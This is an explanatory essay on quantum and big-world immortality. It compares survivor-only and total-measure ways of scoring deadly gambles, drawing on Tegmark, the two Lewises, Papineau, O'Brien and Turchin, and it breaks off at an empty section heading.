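# Does it matter that some copy of you always survives? Quantum and big-world immortality judged by measure-based decision theory

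## The claim that someone like you always survives, and what is needed to judge it

Quantum immortality is the claim that, if every possible outcome of a quantum event really happens, a conscious being should always expect to find itself alive. Some version of that being survives any danger, and the versions that die are no longer there to notice. *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (Mallah, 2009) reports that Hugh Everett, the physicist whose work in the 1950s made the idea possible, seems to have believed it privately, perhaps as early as 1957, but never published it. Euan Squires included a version in a 1986 book, and the physicist Max Tegmark made the idea widely known about a decade later.

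The claim mixes a question about what exists with a question about what to do. *Forever and Again* (Turchin, 2018) separates the two into a factual condition and a decision condition. The factual condition is that for any situation in which a person dies, the universe contains a copy who lived through that exact moment. The decision condition is that a person who learns this should act as if immortal. Turchin is more sympathetic to the idea than most who have written on it, but the separation is also useful to critics, because the existence of surviving copies would not by itself settle how much risk anyone should take.

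### Branches and their weights

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by its state. Before a measurement the state can be a superposition, meaning a combination of several alternatives, each with its own number, the amplitude. Take a particle whose spin always comes out either "up" or "down" when someone measures it. Its state beforehand might be

α (up) + β (down)

where α and β are the amplitudes. The experimenter only ever sees one result. On the older textbook account, the measurement makes the state collapse at random onto one of the alternatives, and the other is gone.

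The many-worlds interpretation, which Everett proposed in 1957, does without the collapse: all outcomes of the measurement occur, each in its own branch. Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, boils it down to a single postulate, that every isolated system obeys the Schrödinger equation, the ordinary law for how quantum states change over time. The universe as a whole is an isolated system, so it obeys the equation too, and so does the experimenter inside it. After the measurement the state is therefore

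α (up, and an experimenter who saw up) + β (down, and an experimenter who saw down)

Both experimenters exist, and both remember being the same person a moment earlier.

Contact with the surroundings soon spreads the difference between the two parts over so many particles that they no longer noticeably interfere with each other. Physicists call this process decoherence. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) uses "branches" for the effectively separate histories into which decoherence divides the quantum state. Everett's theory has no extra law that splits the world at a special instant. As Tegmark points out, there is only ever one quantum state, and decoherence calculations show when two parts of it can be treated as approximately separate.

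The Born rule connects the amplitudes to experiment. It says that the probability of an outcome equals its squared amplitude (strictly, the square of the amplitude's size, since amplitudes can be complex numbers). If α is 0.6 and β is 0.8, the probabilities are 0.36 for up and 0.64 for down, and a long run of measurements will give results in about those proportions. It is clear enough what the 0.36 is a probability of in a world with collapse, but much less clear if both results happen, and *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) lists this among the interpretation's notable difficulties. For now, we can call the weight of a branch its measure, a more neutral term that leaves open what the weight means. For quantum branches, the measure is the squared amplitude.

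Counting branches can't replace weighing them, because there is no definite number of branches, as advocates of many worlds admit. The number depends on how finely one describes them. By contrast, Baxter (2026) notes in *The Future-Record Model of Everettian Probability* that dividing an outcome more finely leaves its total weight unchanged. Mallah makes the same point about a person growing older in safety, who splits over the years into a huge number N of different people. The person's total measure does not grow N-fold, because the N branches share the original squared amplitude. So describing a gamble as leading to "one branch where the player lives and one where the player dies" leaves out the weight of each branch.

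### Worlds large enough to hold a copy

Quantum mechanics is only one way to get a survivor. A big world is any reality large enough to contain every possible continuation of an agent, and an infinite classical universe might qualify. A brain has a finite number of atoms and so a finite number of possible states, which a large and varied enough universe will repeat. Turchin cites Tegmark's estimate that the nearest identical copy of a person is about 10^(10^29) metres away.

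Endless time could also produce copies of you, as endless space could. In *Boltzmannian Immortality*, Loew starts from statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat and disorder by the behaviour of particles. In that theory, disordered particles have a tiny chance of falling into an ordered arrangement. Loew argues that, given infinite time, such accidents will almost surely produce an exact duplicate of any person as they were shortly before death. Some philosophers and physicists consider the possibility of a still larger reality that contains every possible computation. Big-world immortality is the claim that an agent should always expect to find itself alive because copies of it exist somewhere in such a world, with or without quantum branching.

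All of these arguments depend on the idea of a continuation, a later mind that remembers being the agent and carries on from its present state. In Turchin's simple formulation, an observer-moment is the shortest slice of a person's experience, and O(I, t) is the one that person I has at time t. Immortality means that for every O(I, t) there exists at least one O(I, t+1), so no observer-moment is the last. This is a very weak form of immortality, because it requires only that a next moment exist, however little weight that moment has and however unwell the person in it is. It also assumes that a copy with the right memories is the same person in the way that matters, which many people would deny, particularly for a duplicate that arose by chance in a remote part of the universe.

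### The argument, premise by premise

The usual test case is quantum roulette, better known as quantum suicide, a thought experiment in which a quantum event decides whether a player dies at once or survives and collects a prize. The full argument that the player has nothing to fear is as follows.

1. Every outcome of the quantum event is real.
2. In at least one of those outcomes the agent survives.
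3. The agent cannot experience being dead.
4. So the agent should expect to survive.
5. So the agent may discount the risk of death when deciding what to do.

None of the positions in this debate gives anyone a reason to harm themselves, and a reader troubled by such thoughts should contact a crisis line or a doctor.

Tegmark's 1997 paper is the best-known source for the conclusion about expectation. In it, the player expects survival "with 100% certainty", given many worlds and certain conditions on how the death comes about. Tegmark later came to expect only the ordinary odds of survival. O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, argues that if there is no life after death, the player can observe only survival, so its subjective probability is 1. O'Brien also reports that people who take many worlds seriously disagree about this conclusion. The physicist Sean Carroll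 and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace are among those who reject it. They accept that a survivor exists, so they must reject something later in the list.

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "expect". O'Brien distinguishes what an agent should expect to happen from where the agent should expect to find itself. The Born rule answers the first question, and it counts futures in which the agent dies at their full weight. The second question is conditional on the agent still existing. O'Brien compares it with wondering what sort of home one could provide if one had a child. One's income in futures without a child does not affect the answer, but leaving those futures out does not imply that they are unlikely or unimportant.

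In Baxter's calculation, survival has weight p and death has weight 1 − p. Baxter keeps only the outcomes that contain a later continuation of the player and divides each one's weight by the total weight of those kept. Only survival remains, so the result is p/p, which is 1 however small p may be. Baxter treats this as a conditional probability, the chance of survival given that the outcome contains a survivor. The unconditional probability of survival is still p. Baxter adds that the model does not determine how the player should value the two outcomes.

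Both sides can therefore agree on the probability of 1. But getting from "some continuation survives" to "the risk does not matter" requires a premise about value that is not in the list. Someone can be certain that every survivor will find itself alive and still object to there being fewer survivors, or to the survivors having less total weight.

### Two ways to score a gamble

Decision theory makes the missing premise easier to see. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The scale has no natural zero, like temperature in Celsius, so adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change which actions the agent prefers. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A fair coin toss between outcomes with utilities of 40 and 0 has an expected utility of 20, so an agent that maximises expected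 utility would prefer a certain outcome with a utility of 25. Under many worlds, the measure of a branch replaces probability in this sum.

The question is which branches an agent should weigh when making a choice. The philosopher Peter J. Lewis imagined someone invited to share the box with Schrödinger's cat for an hour, at even odds of death. Refusing carried a risk of an unpleasant but survivable punishment. Lewis argued that on the "many minds" theory, a close relative of many worlds, the person should get in. In *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, Papineau replied that this advice assumes an agent should weigh only the results its successors will experience. If an agent should instead weigh good and bad results whether or not it has a successor there to experience them, the person should stay out, just as in a single world.

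Each assumption gives a scoring rule. Let mᵢ be the measure of branch i and uᵢ the utility of what happens in it.

*Total-measure rule:* score = Σ mᵢuᵢ, summed over all branches, including those where the agent is dead.

*Survivor-only rule:* score = Σ mᵢuᵢ ÷ Σ mᵢ, with both sums taken only over branches where the agent is alive.

Now take a small case. A device kills the player with weight 1/2 and otherwise pays a prize. Being alive is worth 100, the prize adds 10, and death counts as 0. Declining to play leads to life without the prize in every branch, which scores 100 under both rules. Playing comes out like this:

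Total-measure rule: (1/2 × 110) + (1/2 × 0) = 55

Survivor-only rule: (1/2 × 110) ÷ 1/2 = 110

With 55 against 100, the total-measure rule favours declining by a wide margin. With 110 against 100, the survivor-only rule favours playing.

Only the division by 1/2 changes the result. Without it, the sum over living branches is also 55, because a branch worth 0 adds nothing. This is why O'Brien insists that the branches without a survivor are "discarded altogether" and do not get a utility of zero. Mallah thinks the error lies in this same division. In ordinary life a person's total measure stays constant, so measure and probability rise and fall together and are easy to confuse. When the person dies in some branches, the total shrinks, and dividing by the smaller total brings the survivors' share back up to 1 even though no surviving branch has gained any measure.

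The two rules also treat the value of death differently. The total-measure rule needs a value for death relative to the other outcomes before it can score an option. That value need not be zero or negative, because only the gaps between the values count. If we add 50 to every value, so that death counts 50, life 150 and life with the prize 160, the rule still favours declining, now by 150 to 105. Papineau stresses that death need not be bad in itself to be worth avoiding, so long as it is worth less than surviving. Changing death's value while leaving the others alone can alter the verdict. On the original scale the two options tie when death is worth 90, since half of 110 plus half of 90 is 100, so an agent would have to think death only slightly worse than life to find this gamble attractive.

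No such adjustment affects the survivor-only rule, because that rule leaves out death and any value assigned to it. The odds of dying don't affect it either. If the device killed with weight 0.99, the total-measure score for playing would fall to 1.1, but the survivor-only score would stay at 110.

The example is artificially simple because the player has nobody else to think of, as Lewis stipulated in the original case. O'Brien applies survivor-only reasoning solely to value that comes from the agent's own experience, so the grief of family and friends still counts in the branches where the agent has died. Even an agent that accepts the rule for itself would usually have to include those losses.

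To judge the argument, we first need to ask whether a surviving continuation exists and in what state. We then need to ask whether branches without the agent count, why the weights should guide decisions, and what the calculation gives for a deadly gamble. The remaining topics are the choice of a policy when every computation is real (which updateless decision theory addresses), what one's own survival is evidence of, plans that ensure at least one branch survives, and the case of an artificial agent that may stop running.

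## Checking whether a surviving continuation exists, and in what state

The argument's first two premises are that every outcome of the quantum event is real and that the agent survives in at least one of them. Both look simple in quantum roulette, because the player either dies at once or survives unharmed. Ordinary dangers are less clear-cut, and people who survive them may be injured.

### Where the idea came from

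The idea is older than quantum mechanics. Turchin finds a version in the nineteenth-century poet Heinrich Heine, who reasoned that a finite number of atoms, recombining for an infinite time, must repeat every arrangement they have ever formed. Friedrich Nietzsche's eternal return is the best-known form of this thought. If lives only repeated exactly, everyone would die again at the same point. But Turchin argues that endless recombination would also produce lives that match a person's own up to the moment of death and then continue, a consequence that Nietzsche either missed or ignored.

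Many worlds supplies those alternative endings immediately, in other branches. It's uncertain how far Everett believed in them. One biographer, Eugene Shikhovtsev, reports the private belief mentioned earlier, but another, Peter Byrne, thinks it unlikely because the theory guarantees only that most of one's copies will die. After Squires's 1986 book, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Bruno Marchal, who worked on theoretical computer science and the philosophy of mind, independently published versions of the thought experiment in the late 1980s. Tegmark's paper followed in 1997, and a physics journal published it in 1998.

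### What the thought experiment requires

*Schrödinger's Rabbits* (Bruce, 2004) quotes a cautionary note that Tegmark wrote after popular articles about quantum roulette brought him a lot of correspondence. In it he sets three conditions: the trigger must be quantum, death or unconsciousness must come before the player can become aware of the result, and the event must be virtually certain to kill, not just injure. He adds that most accidents and common causes of death do not meet all three.

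The first condition ensures that a surviving branch exists. If a trigger depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd, the player would die in practically every branch or in none, because the digit is the same in all of them. Bruce doubts that this condition excludes much in practice, because chaotic processes quickly magnify quantum differences. In a drum of tumbling lottery balls, a tiny change in the position of an electron on the other side of the world soon changes which ball comes out. If that is right, many everyday accidents also have branches in which they don't happen.

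The second condition concerns players who are doomed but still conscious. Someone who sees the losing result and has a second left to live is a continuation of the player, with all the player's memories. Even if nobody can experience being dead, this person still experiences that second. Tegmark therefore required the whole event to be much faster than human perception, which takes about a hundredth of a second according to the paper.

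Not learning the result isn't enough to let the player expect certain survival. Bruce considers someone who has not looked during the minutes between the draw and its consequence. By then the branches have separated, and the person is already in one of them, very probably a losing one. Bruce would be terrified in that position. The philosopher Charles Sebens goes further and argues that any delay, even one too short for a thought, spoils the expectation of certain survival, because during it several copies exist and only one of them is going to live.

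*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* avoids this problem by considering only cases with no delay. Its natural example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a random quantum fluctuation shifts a small region of space into a lower energy state. The region would then expand at the speed of light and almost certainly destroy all life in its path. No warning can travel faster than light, so nobody could see it coming, and few other dangers come as close to having no delay.

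The third condition is there because even the survivor-only rule counts branches where the agent is alive but badly hurt. If the prize is rare enough, these branches can easily outweigh the ones where the agent wins unharmed. For this reason, Turchin regards quantum immortality as one of the strongest arguments against self-harm.

### Why Tegmark did not expect to live forever

Tegmark at first accepted the argument about roulette but not its extension to all deaths. In a note that Mallah quotes, Tegmark explains that dying normally passes through "a whole continuum of states of progressively decreasing self-awareness". The roulette argument works only because roulette forces an abrupt transition. In old age, brain cells fail gradually, and a person can go on feeling self-aware, but less and less so, until the final change is very small. Bruce reports that the philosopher David Wallace made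 a similar point about space. Consciousness presumably depends on large groups of neurons, and a smaller group can sustain a little of it after the rest of the brain has gone.

If so, the agent always has a next moment of experience, as the immortality argument requires, but that moment may be dimmer than the last. The agent's experience can fade towards nothing without a sudden jump to that of a healthy survivor.

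Mallah also rejects immortality, but thinks Tegmark's reason is the wrong one. Tegmark had compared the last stage of a fading mind to the death of an amoeba. Mallah replied that it would make no difference if the amoeba disappeared completely, because removing something from one branch doesn't affect the others. In other branches the brain cells didn't fail, and the people there are fully conscious. Mallah thinks nobody is immortal because the total measure of these fully conscious branches shrinks over time.

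The physicist Chad Orzel noticed the same gap but drew a different conclusion. In *You Will Never Die* (2011), he concedes that biological processes are not single quantum choices, but says that at some level they are accumulations of enormous numbers of them. He argues that anyone who accepts the multiverse therefore has no good reason to reject immortality. In the branch where Orzel never dies, everyone else still appears to decline in the usual way.

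Suppose a patient recovers from an illness with weight 0.1 and slowly fades away with weight 0.9. While the fading patients still have some awareness, every branch contains a continuation, so the survivor-only rule discards nothing and recovery keeps its ordinary share of 0.1. Once the last awareness has gone, the rule drops those branches, and the share of recovery becomes 0.1/0.1, or 1. The result therefore depends on when the agent divides by the surviving weight. An agent that looks ahead one moment at a time from its current state should mostly expect to fade, but one that looks ahead to next year and counts only those alive then will find only recoveries.

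So Mallah and Orzel are right that a healthy continuation exists, and gradual death does not remove it. Tegmark's reply is better read as a claim about what most of a dying person's next moments are like. It weakens the claim that the person should expect a sudden rescue, if barely conscious minds count as continuations.

### The same result without quantum mechanics

Rejecting many worlds isn't enough to avoid the argument. Tegmark (2009), in *Many Worlds in Context*, finds that all of the most controversial issues about Everett's theory also arise outside quantum mechanics, and survival is a good example. Mallah asks the reader to imagine all the copies of one person, on planets scattered across an infinite classical universe, playing roulette with an ordinary, non-quantum device. Because of tiny differences between the devices, half of the players die and the rest survive.

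Turchin reduces this version to two assumptions. The universe must be large enough to contain the required copies, and the correct theory of personal identity must be "copy-friendly", meaning that a person continues if a suitable copy exists.

For the first assumption, Turchin uses Tegmark's classification of possible multiverses into four levels. Level 1 is ordinary space beyond the distance we can see. Level 2 consists of other regions that formed in the early universe and may have different physical laws. Level 3 is many worlds, and Level 4 contains every mathematical structure. A reality that contains every possible computation resembles Level 4. It makes the existence question almost trivial, because those computations include every one that continues from an agent's present state.

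But a large universe ensures a surviving continuation only if minds are finite and the universe is varied. Turchin cites an estimate that a person's conscious memories amount to about 2.5 gigabytes, which would allow roughly 10^(10^10) different human minds. Variety matters because even an infinite universe could repeat the same fatal accident forever without including an escape. Turchin gives the example of a pilot whose spacecraft is falling into the Sun. In a sufficiently varied universe, a passing alien rescues some pilot with exactly the same memories. More often, Turchin suggests, the pilot wakes up and finds that the fall was a dream.

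Turchin considers Level 1 better supported than many worlds, because inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, generally predicts infinite space. Turchin accepts that this evidence is indirect. Turchin also argues that nobody could ever prove the universe finite, so nobody could disprove this kind of immortality, which may be true but isn't a reason to believe in it.

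### Which copy counts as a continuation

The dreaming pilot shows how much depends on the second assumption. Nothing that happened on the falling spacecraft caused the dreamer to exist. The only connection between the two people is that they have the same memories.

Turchin's table combines three views of identity with three views of how much exists. "Yes" in a cell means that this kind of immortality would work.

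| View of identity | Many worlds | Big world from inflation | Only the visible universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the same information is enough | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consciousness must be causally continuous | Yes | No | No |
| Open individualism: all sentient beings are at bottom the same | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle row shows the real difference between the quantum and big-world versions. A survivor in another quantum branch is connected by an unbroken causal chain to the same person a moment ago, while a copy on a remote planet has a separate history. *Quantum Immortality*, a short entry by Halfwit and Vladimir_Nesov on the discussion site LessWrong, defines the quantum claim as needing both many worlds and the view that a person is a pattern. On Turchin's analysis, the quantum version doesn't need the pattern view.

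The answer is yes in six of the nine cells. Turchin refers to this two-thirds share when discussing how likely the idea is, then chooses an illustrative credence of 0.5. Turchin admits that the figures are arbitrary, and they deserve very little weight. The cells are not equally probable, and the columns can overlap, since the many-worlds interpretation could be true in an infinite universe. All three cells in the bottom row are yes because, on that view, anyone else's survival is as good as one's own, which would comfort few people. Without that row, the count falls to three out of six.

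Turchin supports the information view with Derek Parfit's thought experiment about travel to Mars, in which a machine scans a traveller, destroys the original and builds an exact copy on Mars from the transmitted data. Turchin argues that anyone willing to travel this way should also accept a remote copy as survival, since the only difference is that the copy already exists and nobody has to send any data. That difference matters to a defender of causal continuity, because the person on Mars remembers the traveller's childhood as a result of the traveller having lived it, while the remote copy would have the same memories even if the traveller had never been born.

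Causal continuity also has problems. Turchin asks whether a patient whose brain activity nearly stops under anaesthesia has died, and points out that two later minds could both follow smoothly from one earlier mind. Mallah thinks that identity over time is not a fundamental fact, but also objects to one way believers in immortality use remote copies. Suppose one Bob lived in the distant past, and a million Bobs later evolved on separate planets with no connection to him. If a person's consciousness continues in whatever later minds resemble it, the million Bobs must share the first Bob's measure. Yet if he had never lived, their measure would have no such limit. It's hard to see how the first Bob's life could reduce the amount of consciousness on a million unconnected planets.

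Even within quantum branching, whether a survivor of roulette is a continuation of the player depends on what happens to a person who splits in two. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* describes three accounts. On Parfit's, psychological continuity is what matters, both successors have it equally, and there is no further fact about which of them is the original. On Theodore Sider's, the present person stands in the right relation to both. On David Lewis's, two people were there all along, sharing a body until the split. The survivor is a continuation of the player in every sense on the first two accounts. On the third, one person survives and another dies, so someone about to play could wonder which of the two they are.

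### What the typical survivor is like

David Lewis also gave the bleakest account of what survival would involve. (Peter J. Lewis, who discussed the cat's box case earlier, is a different philosopher.) The University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction* traces the thought back to about 1960, when Lewis read a magazine story about a company that claimed to transmit its customers to their destinations but actually duplicated them and killed the originals. Lewis thought a customer should anticipate the experiences of the copy who arrives, because the other branch has no experiences to anticipate. "One surviving branch is good enough," he wrote in a letter in April 2001.

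Two months later, in a lecture in Australia called "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?", Lewis applied this reasoning to everyone. If there is no collapse, each of us should expect to survive every danger. But surviving would not keep us healthy, and Lewis found the prospect terrifying. *Many worlds* (von Fintel, 2011) quotes the lecture's ending, which says that people should mainly expect "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death". Lewis compared this fate to that of the Struldbruggs in *Gulliver's Travels*, who grow old and infirm but cannot die. He did not accept the many-worlds theory and was warning about what it would imply. He died later in 2001, and the lecture was published in 2004.

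The reasoning depends on the relative weights of different ways to survive. Bruce gives the example of a pedestrian in the path of a lorry. Random movements of air molecules could in principle push the pedestrian aside, at odds of perhaps 1 in 10^100. A freak event just large enough to save the pedestrian is far more likely than one large enough to prevent any injury. To use less extreme numbers, suppose the pedestrian survives injured with weight 0.01 and unharmed with weight 0.0001. If we leave out the deaths, survival is certain, but about 99% of the survivors are injured. Most of them are therefore already in poor health when they face the next danger.

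According to Bruce, the physicist David Deutsch was not worried, because he argued that in the great majority of branches where a person lives to an extreme age, they do so thanks to advances in medicine and are reasonably healthy. Turchin applies similar reasoning to cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. If cryonics has a 0.1% chance of working and the chance of living naturally until 2100 is one in a million, then a person who signs up has a thousand times more weight in futures where they are revived than in futures where they live that long naturally. Revival would then account for about 99.9% of their survival in 2100. This calculation doesn't make survival more likely, since the chance that cryonics works is still 0.1%.

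Bruce accepts Deutsch's point only in part, because the existence of many healthy old people elsewhere is no comfort to someone who has just been hit by a lorry. Healthy futures may hold most of the weight of long life before the accident, but from the moment of impact they belong to other branches, and most of the remaining ways to survive are bad.

The philosopher István Aranyosi answered Lewis more directly. *Should we fear quantum torment?* (Aranyosi 2012) uses "quantum torment" for the prospect of living forever in an ever more damaged state. Prince (2012), in *QTI and eternal torment*, summarises the key step as the claim that a branch in which a person dies comes after one in which the person loses consciousness. Aranyosi starts discarding branches when awareness ends, rather than at death as Lewis did, and this changes which survivors remain. In passages that Turchin quotes, Aranyosi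 concludes that a person should expect to keep avoiding serious accidents, by not being hit too hard. Aranyosi adds that a badly damaged brain is less able to suffer, and that people who emerge from a coma do not remember it. The worst likely outcome would then be a very brief moment of possibly painful awareness, not endless torment.

This works best for dangers that quickly knock a person out. Turchin objects that cancer, paralysis and severe depression can continue for years without affecting consciousness, so moving the dividing line from death to unconsciousness leaves those sufferers in the calculation. Pain that comes with full awareness is the hard case for Aranyosi, and it is common enough in ordinary illness. Turchin nevertheless expects extreme decline to give way eventually to stranger forms of survival, such as waking from a simulation or revival by a future artificial intelligence.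 (Turchin also thinks that failing minds could merge with others and so regain measure, which raises the question of what measure is.)

In the largest ensembles, a surviving copy may not even be in a recognisable world. Turchin reports an argument by Allan Randall that the most likely result is chaotic observers that form at random, rather than rescue or endless old age. A reality that contains every computation includes some that continue a dying person's thoughts in a healthy body, and others that continue them for a moment and then turn to noise. We can't tell which kind is typical without a rule for weighting the computations.

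### A checklist for claims of survival

Three checks help with any claim that some copy of an agent will survive a particular danger.

1. *Which ensemble?* Find out whether the survivor lives in another quantum branch, in a distant part of space or in some computation, and whether that ensemble is varied enough to include an escape from this danger.
2. *Which notion of continuation?* Decide whether the right memories are enough or whether there must also be a causal link, then see whether the survivor meets that standard.
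3. *What condition is the survivor in?* Starting from the moment of choice, compare the weights of the different ways to stay alive, including the injured and the barely conscious.

Vacuum decay passes all three checks easily if many worlds is true. In the branches where no bubble formed, people carry on unharmed, with an unbroken causal link to their earlier selves. A long and painful illness passes the first two checks, but most of the patients still alive after several years may be very ill. For the pilot who is already close to the Sun, practically the only healthy survivors are people elsewhere who happen to have the same memories, and anyone who thinks survival requires a causal link would say the pilot is about to die.

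## Deciding whether branches without you count

Suppose a danger has passed the earlier checks, so that a healthy continuation of the agent exists in some branch. The philosophers who argue about quantum roulette mostly grant this much. They disagree about which of two premises the agent should bring to the decision. Papineau sets the two side by side, and in slightly simplified form they are:

*Survivor premise:* judge a choice by the good and bad results it brings to your living successors.

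Under the *all-branches premise*, you judge a choice by its good and bad results in every future branch, whether or not you have a successor there to experience them.

A successor is a continuation of you in one of the branches that follow the choice. Under both premises, results count in proportion to their weight. The survivor premise leads to the survivor-only rule, and the all-branches premise leads to the total-measure rule.

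### Peter Lewis's argument for getting in the box

Peter J. Lewis (2000), in *What is it like to be Schrodinger's cat?*, presented the case of the cat's box as an objection to the many-minds theory, because the advice it seemed to give was absurd. As Papineau reconstructs it, the argument goes like this:

1. Someone who observes a chancy quantum event has one successor for each outcome.
2. That person should judge a choice by what it brings to those successors, in proportion to the probability of each outcome.
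3. One of the two outcomes in the box is fatal, so it leaves no successor.
4. The relevant probabilities therefore cover only the other outcome. They must still add up to 1, so the person should be certain of coming out unharmed.
5. Refusing brings some successors a nasty punishment, so the person should get in.

The fourth step is a renormalisation, which divides the surviving weights by their total so that they add up to 1 again. The two scoring rules differ by this same division. Lewis applied it only to the person inside the box. Someone outside who bets on the cat has a successor in both branches, and Lewis thought that person should take the bet only at better than even odds. So the 50% chance of a fatal outcome counts in full for the person outside but not at all for the person inside. Lewis saw no conflict, on the grounds that subjective probabilities belong to a particular observer.

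### Papineau looks for a reason to ignore the fatal branch

Papineau replied in the same journal, *Analysis*, in 2003. He found no clear defence of the survivor premise in Lewis's paper, so he examined three that might underlie it.

One could argue that only experiences have value, so a branch in which the agent experiences nothing is neither good nor bad and can be left out of the calculation. Papineau replies that people can care about things nobody will experience. Someone may want a secret garden to flourish after their death, even if they know that no conscious being will ever enjoy it, and this wish is unusual but makes perfect sense. Papineau adds that the argument would also dismiss ordinary risks of death in a single world. A person with a 50% chance of dying would face one good outcome and one that didn't matter, so they would have nothing to worry about. Hardly anyone reasons that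 way about ordinary risks.

The garden example shows that branches without the agent can matter, but not that death must matter to an agent who cares only about their own experiences. For such an agent, Papineau relies instead on the point that death need only be worth less than survival.

The second possible defence, which Papineau calls "premature renormalization", concerns probability. Before the event, survival has a probability of 1/2 relative to the branch the person is in. Afterwards the survivor is in a narrower branch, where survival is already settled, and rightly gives it a probability of 1. The mistake is to apply that later probability before the person has got in the box. Similarly, a lottery winner is certain after the draw that the ticket won, but was not entitled to that certainty when buying the ticket.

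O'Brien objects that this assumes objective probabilities, and under many worlds there are none, because every outcome happens. There are only branch weights, and the two sides disagree about how an agent should turn those into probabilities for making decisions. David Lewis's account of splitting, in which two people are there from the start, would restore genuine uncertainty before the event, but most defenders of many worlds who reject quantum immortality don't accept that account.

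O'Brien is right that Papineau's charge can't refute the survivor premise by itself, but it does remove one argument for the premise. Both sides agree that the survivor will be certain of having survived, and that certainty gives the earlier person no reason to leave out half the weight.

The last defence would make the two premises equivalent. On some versions of the many-minds theory, a branch exists only where a mind experiences it as definite, and the quantum state doesn't divide into recognisable branches by itself. There would then be no branch in which the agent is dead and nobody is watching. Papineau doubts that Lewis had this in mind, because Lewis extended the argument to many-worlds theories in which decoherence or something similar defines the branches. In *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, published the following year, Papineau describes such branches as spreading outwards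 "like ripples on a pond". The photon branches first, then the detector, then the rest of the apparatus, and only later the cat and the observer, so the fatal branch exists in the equipment before it reaches anybody.

If minds did create branches, bystanders' minds would be enough to make the agent's death real. Papineau points out that this would be little comfort, because the theory would give a person reason not to get in the box but would also imply that an act likely to destroy all sentient life is not dangerous.

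### David Lewis and the rule for expectations

David Lewis, who found the prospect of endless survival terrifying, reached the survivor premise by a different route. Ordinarily, people should match their expectations to the chances. A theory in which every outcome happens has no familiar chances, so Lewis thought it needed an additional principle, that people should match their expectations to the "intensities" of branches, his word for their weights. He complained that the old principle could not justify the new one, because intensity and chance are so different. He also insisted that the new principle governs expectations of experience. On this view, there is nothing to expect in a branch without experience, so all of a person's expectation goes to the branches where they survive.

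Papineau found the complaint puzzling because a believer in many worlds would replace the old principle with the new one, and so would have only one principle to defend. The new principle has no deeper justification, but neither does the rule that people in a single world should go by the chances. In *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (2004), he goes further and argues that Everett's theory explains probability better than orthodox views do.

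O'Brien reports that Papineau, in a 2004 paper, accuses David Lewis of modifying the intensity rule without a motive. If the rule applies to events in general, we should expect a death with an intensity of 1/2 as much as we expect a coin to land heads. Papineau notes that Lewis gave no further argument for restricting the rule to experiences. This is a serious gap, because Lewis's conclusion depends entirely on that restriction.

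Paul Tappenden also published a response to Papineau in 2004. According to an abstract in his PhilPeople publication list, a person about to split can, with some qualification, reasonably act as if facing alternative possible outcomes with precise probabilities. This is easy to apply when every outcome leaves a successor. If one outcome leaves no successor, the person still has to decide whether to count it as one of the alternatives, which is the original dispute.

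### Carroll on present wishes and separate successors

People who take many worlds seriously often say they would refuse to play quantum roulette because they would leave their families behind in the losing branches. Bruce finds this reason disturbingly weak, since it doesn't explain why a person with no dependants should refuse. In *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act In This*, a Literary Hub excerpt from his 2019 book *Something Deeply Hidden*, Sean Carroll offers an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone's grief.

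Carroll first asks whether, in a single world, you would mind being killed instantly and without warning. Most people object to this now, even though there would be no "you" to be upset afterwards, because much of how they think about their present lives depends on having a future. Carroll considers this attitude perfectly valid. Under many worlds, a person can likewise want a long and happy life for all of their future versions.

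Carroll's other argument is about whether one successor's gain can make up for another's loss. A philanthropist offers you a million dollars if an electron's spin comes out up, provided that you pay one dollar if it comes out down. Before the measurement you should accept, although one of your successors will certainly be a dollar poorer. Now suppose you have seen the spin come out down, and the philanthropist asks for a dollar because your other copy is receiving a million. You have no reason to pay, because after the split the two of you are different people, as identical twins are, and the other copy's money does nothing for you.

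Carroll concludes that nobody should play quantum roulette or accept losing bargains from philanthropists. But the two cases differ. In the bargain, the person who has seen the spin come out down still exists and has a dollar less. In quantum roulette, if death is truly instantaneous, nobody exists in the losing branch to go uncompensated. The argument from separate successors therefore applies best when there is a delay before death, however short. Without one, the case against playing has to rest on Carroll's point about present wishes.

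The philanthropist's first offer is more useful here because it shows that before a split it is sensible to add up gains and losses across branches according to their weights, which is how the all-branches premise works in everyday decisions. It also shows that the premise allows some risks. If a gain in one branch can outweigh a loss in another, a large enough benefit could justify a small chance of death, as people already assume when they agree to surgery.

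### O'Brien's amended premise

O'Brien gives the most developed recent defence of the survivor premise as it applies to future risks. O'Brien accepts that the garden example refutes Papineau's version of the premise, and amends it so that agents count only their living successors when they assess the value that comes from their own experience. Under the amended premise, the fate of a garden still gets its full weight in every branch, including those where the gardener is dead.

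The amendment fits O'Brien's distinction between "What will happen?" and "Where will I find myself?" An agent worried about supporting a family would ask the first question, and an agent interested only in its own experience might ask the second. Neither question requires any change to the physics, so the distinction also answers the accusation that the survivor premise tampers with quantum theory.

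Papineau's main argument for the all-branches premise was that it leads to the same decisions as ordinary thinking. O'Brien agrees that it does, but sees no great advantage in this, because it would be surprising if a theory as radical as many worlds made no difference to how people should act. Papineau has a possible answer in a footnote, where he argues that our fear of death evolved because it served our ancestors' interests, so a theory on which those interests called for quite different inclinations is suspect. This isn't very persuasive, because evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, and so would have made people cautious even if caution did nothing for their own future experience.

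David Wallace tried to reduce the survivor premise to absurdity. If it rests only on the observation that nobody can experience oblivion, then people in a single world should not expect death either. O'Brien replies that a person in a single world can expect their experience to end, though not to experience the ending, but under many worlds experience always continues somewhere. On Parfit's view of identity, psychological continuity is unbroken, and a quantum death is just a case where the person fails to split in two. This is a good reply to Wallace, who admitted he had no knock-down argument.

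### What it costs to reject the survivor premise

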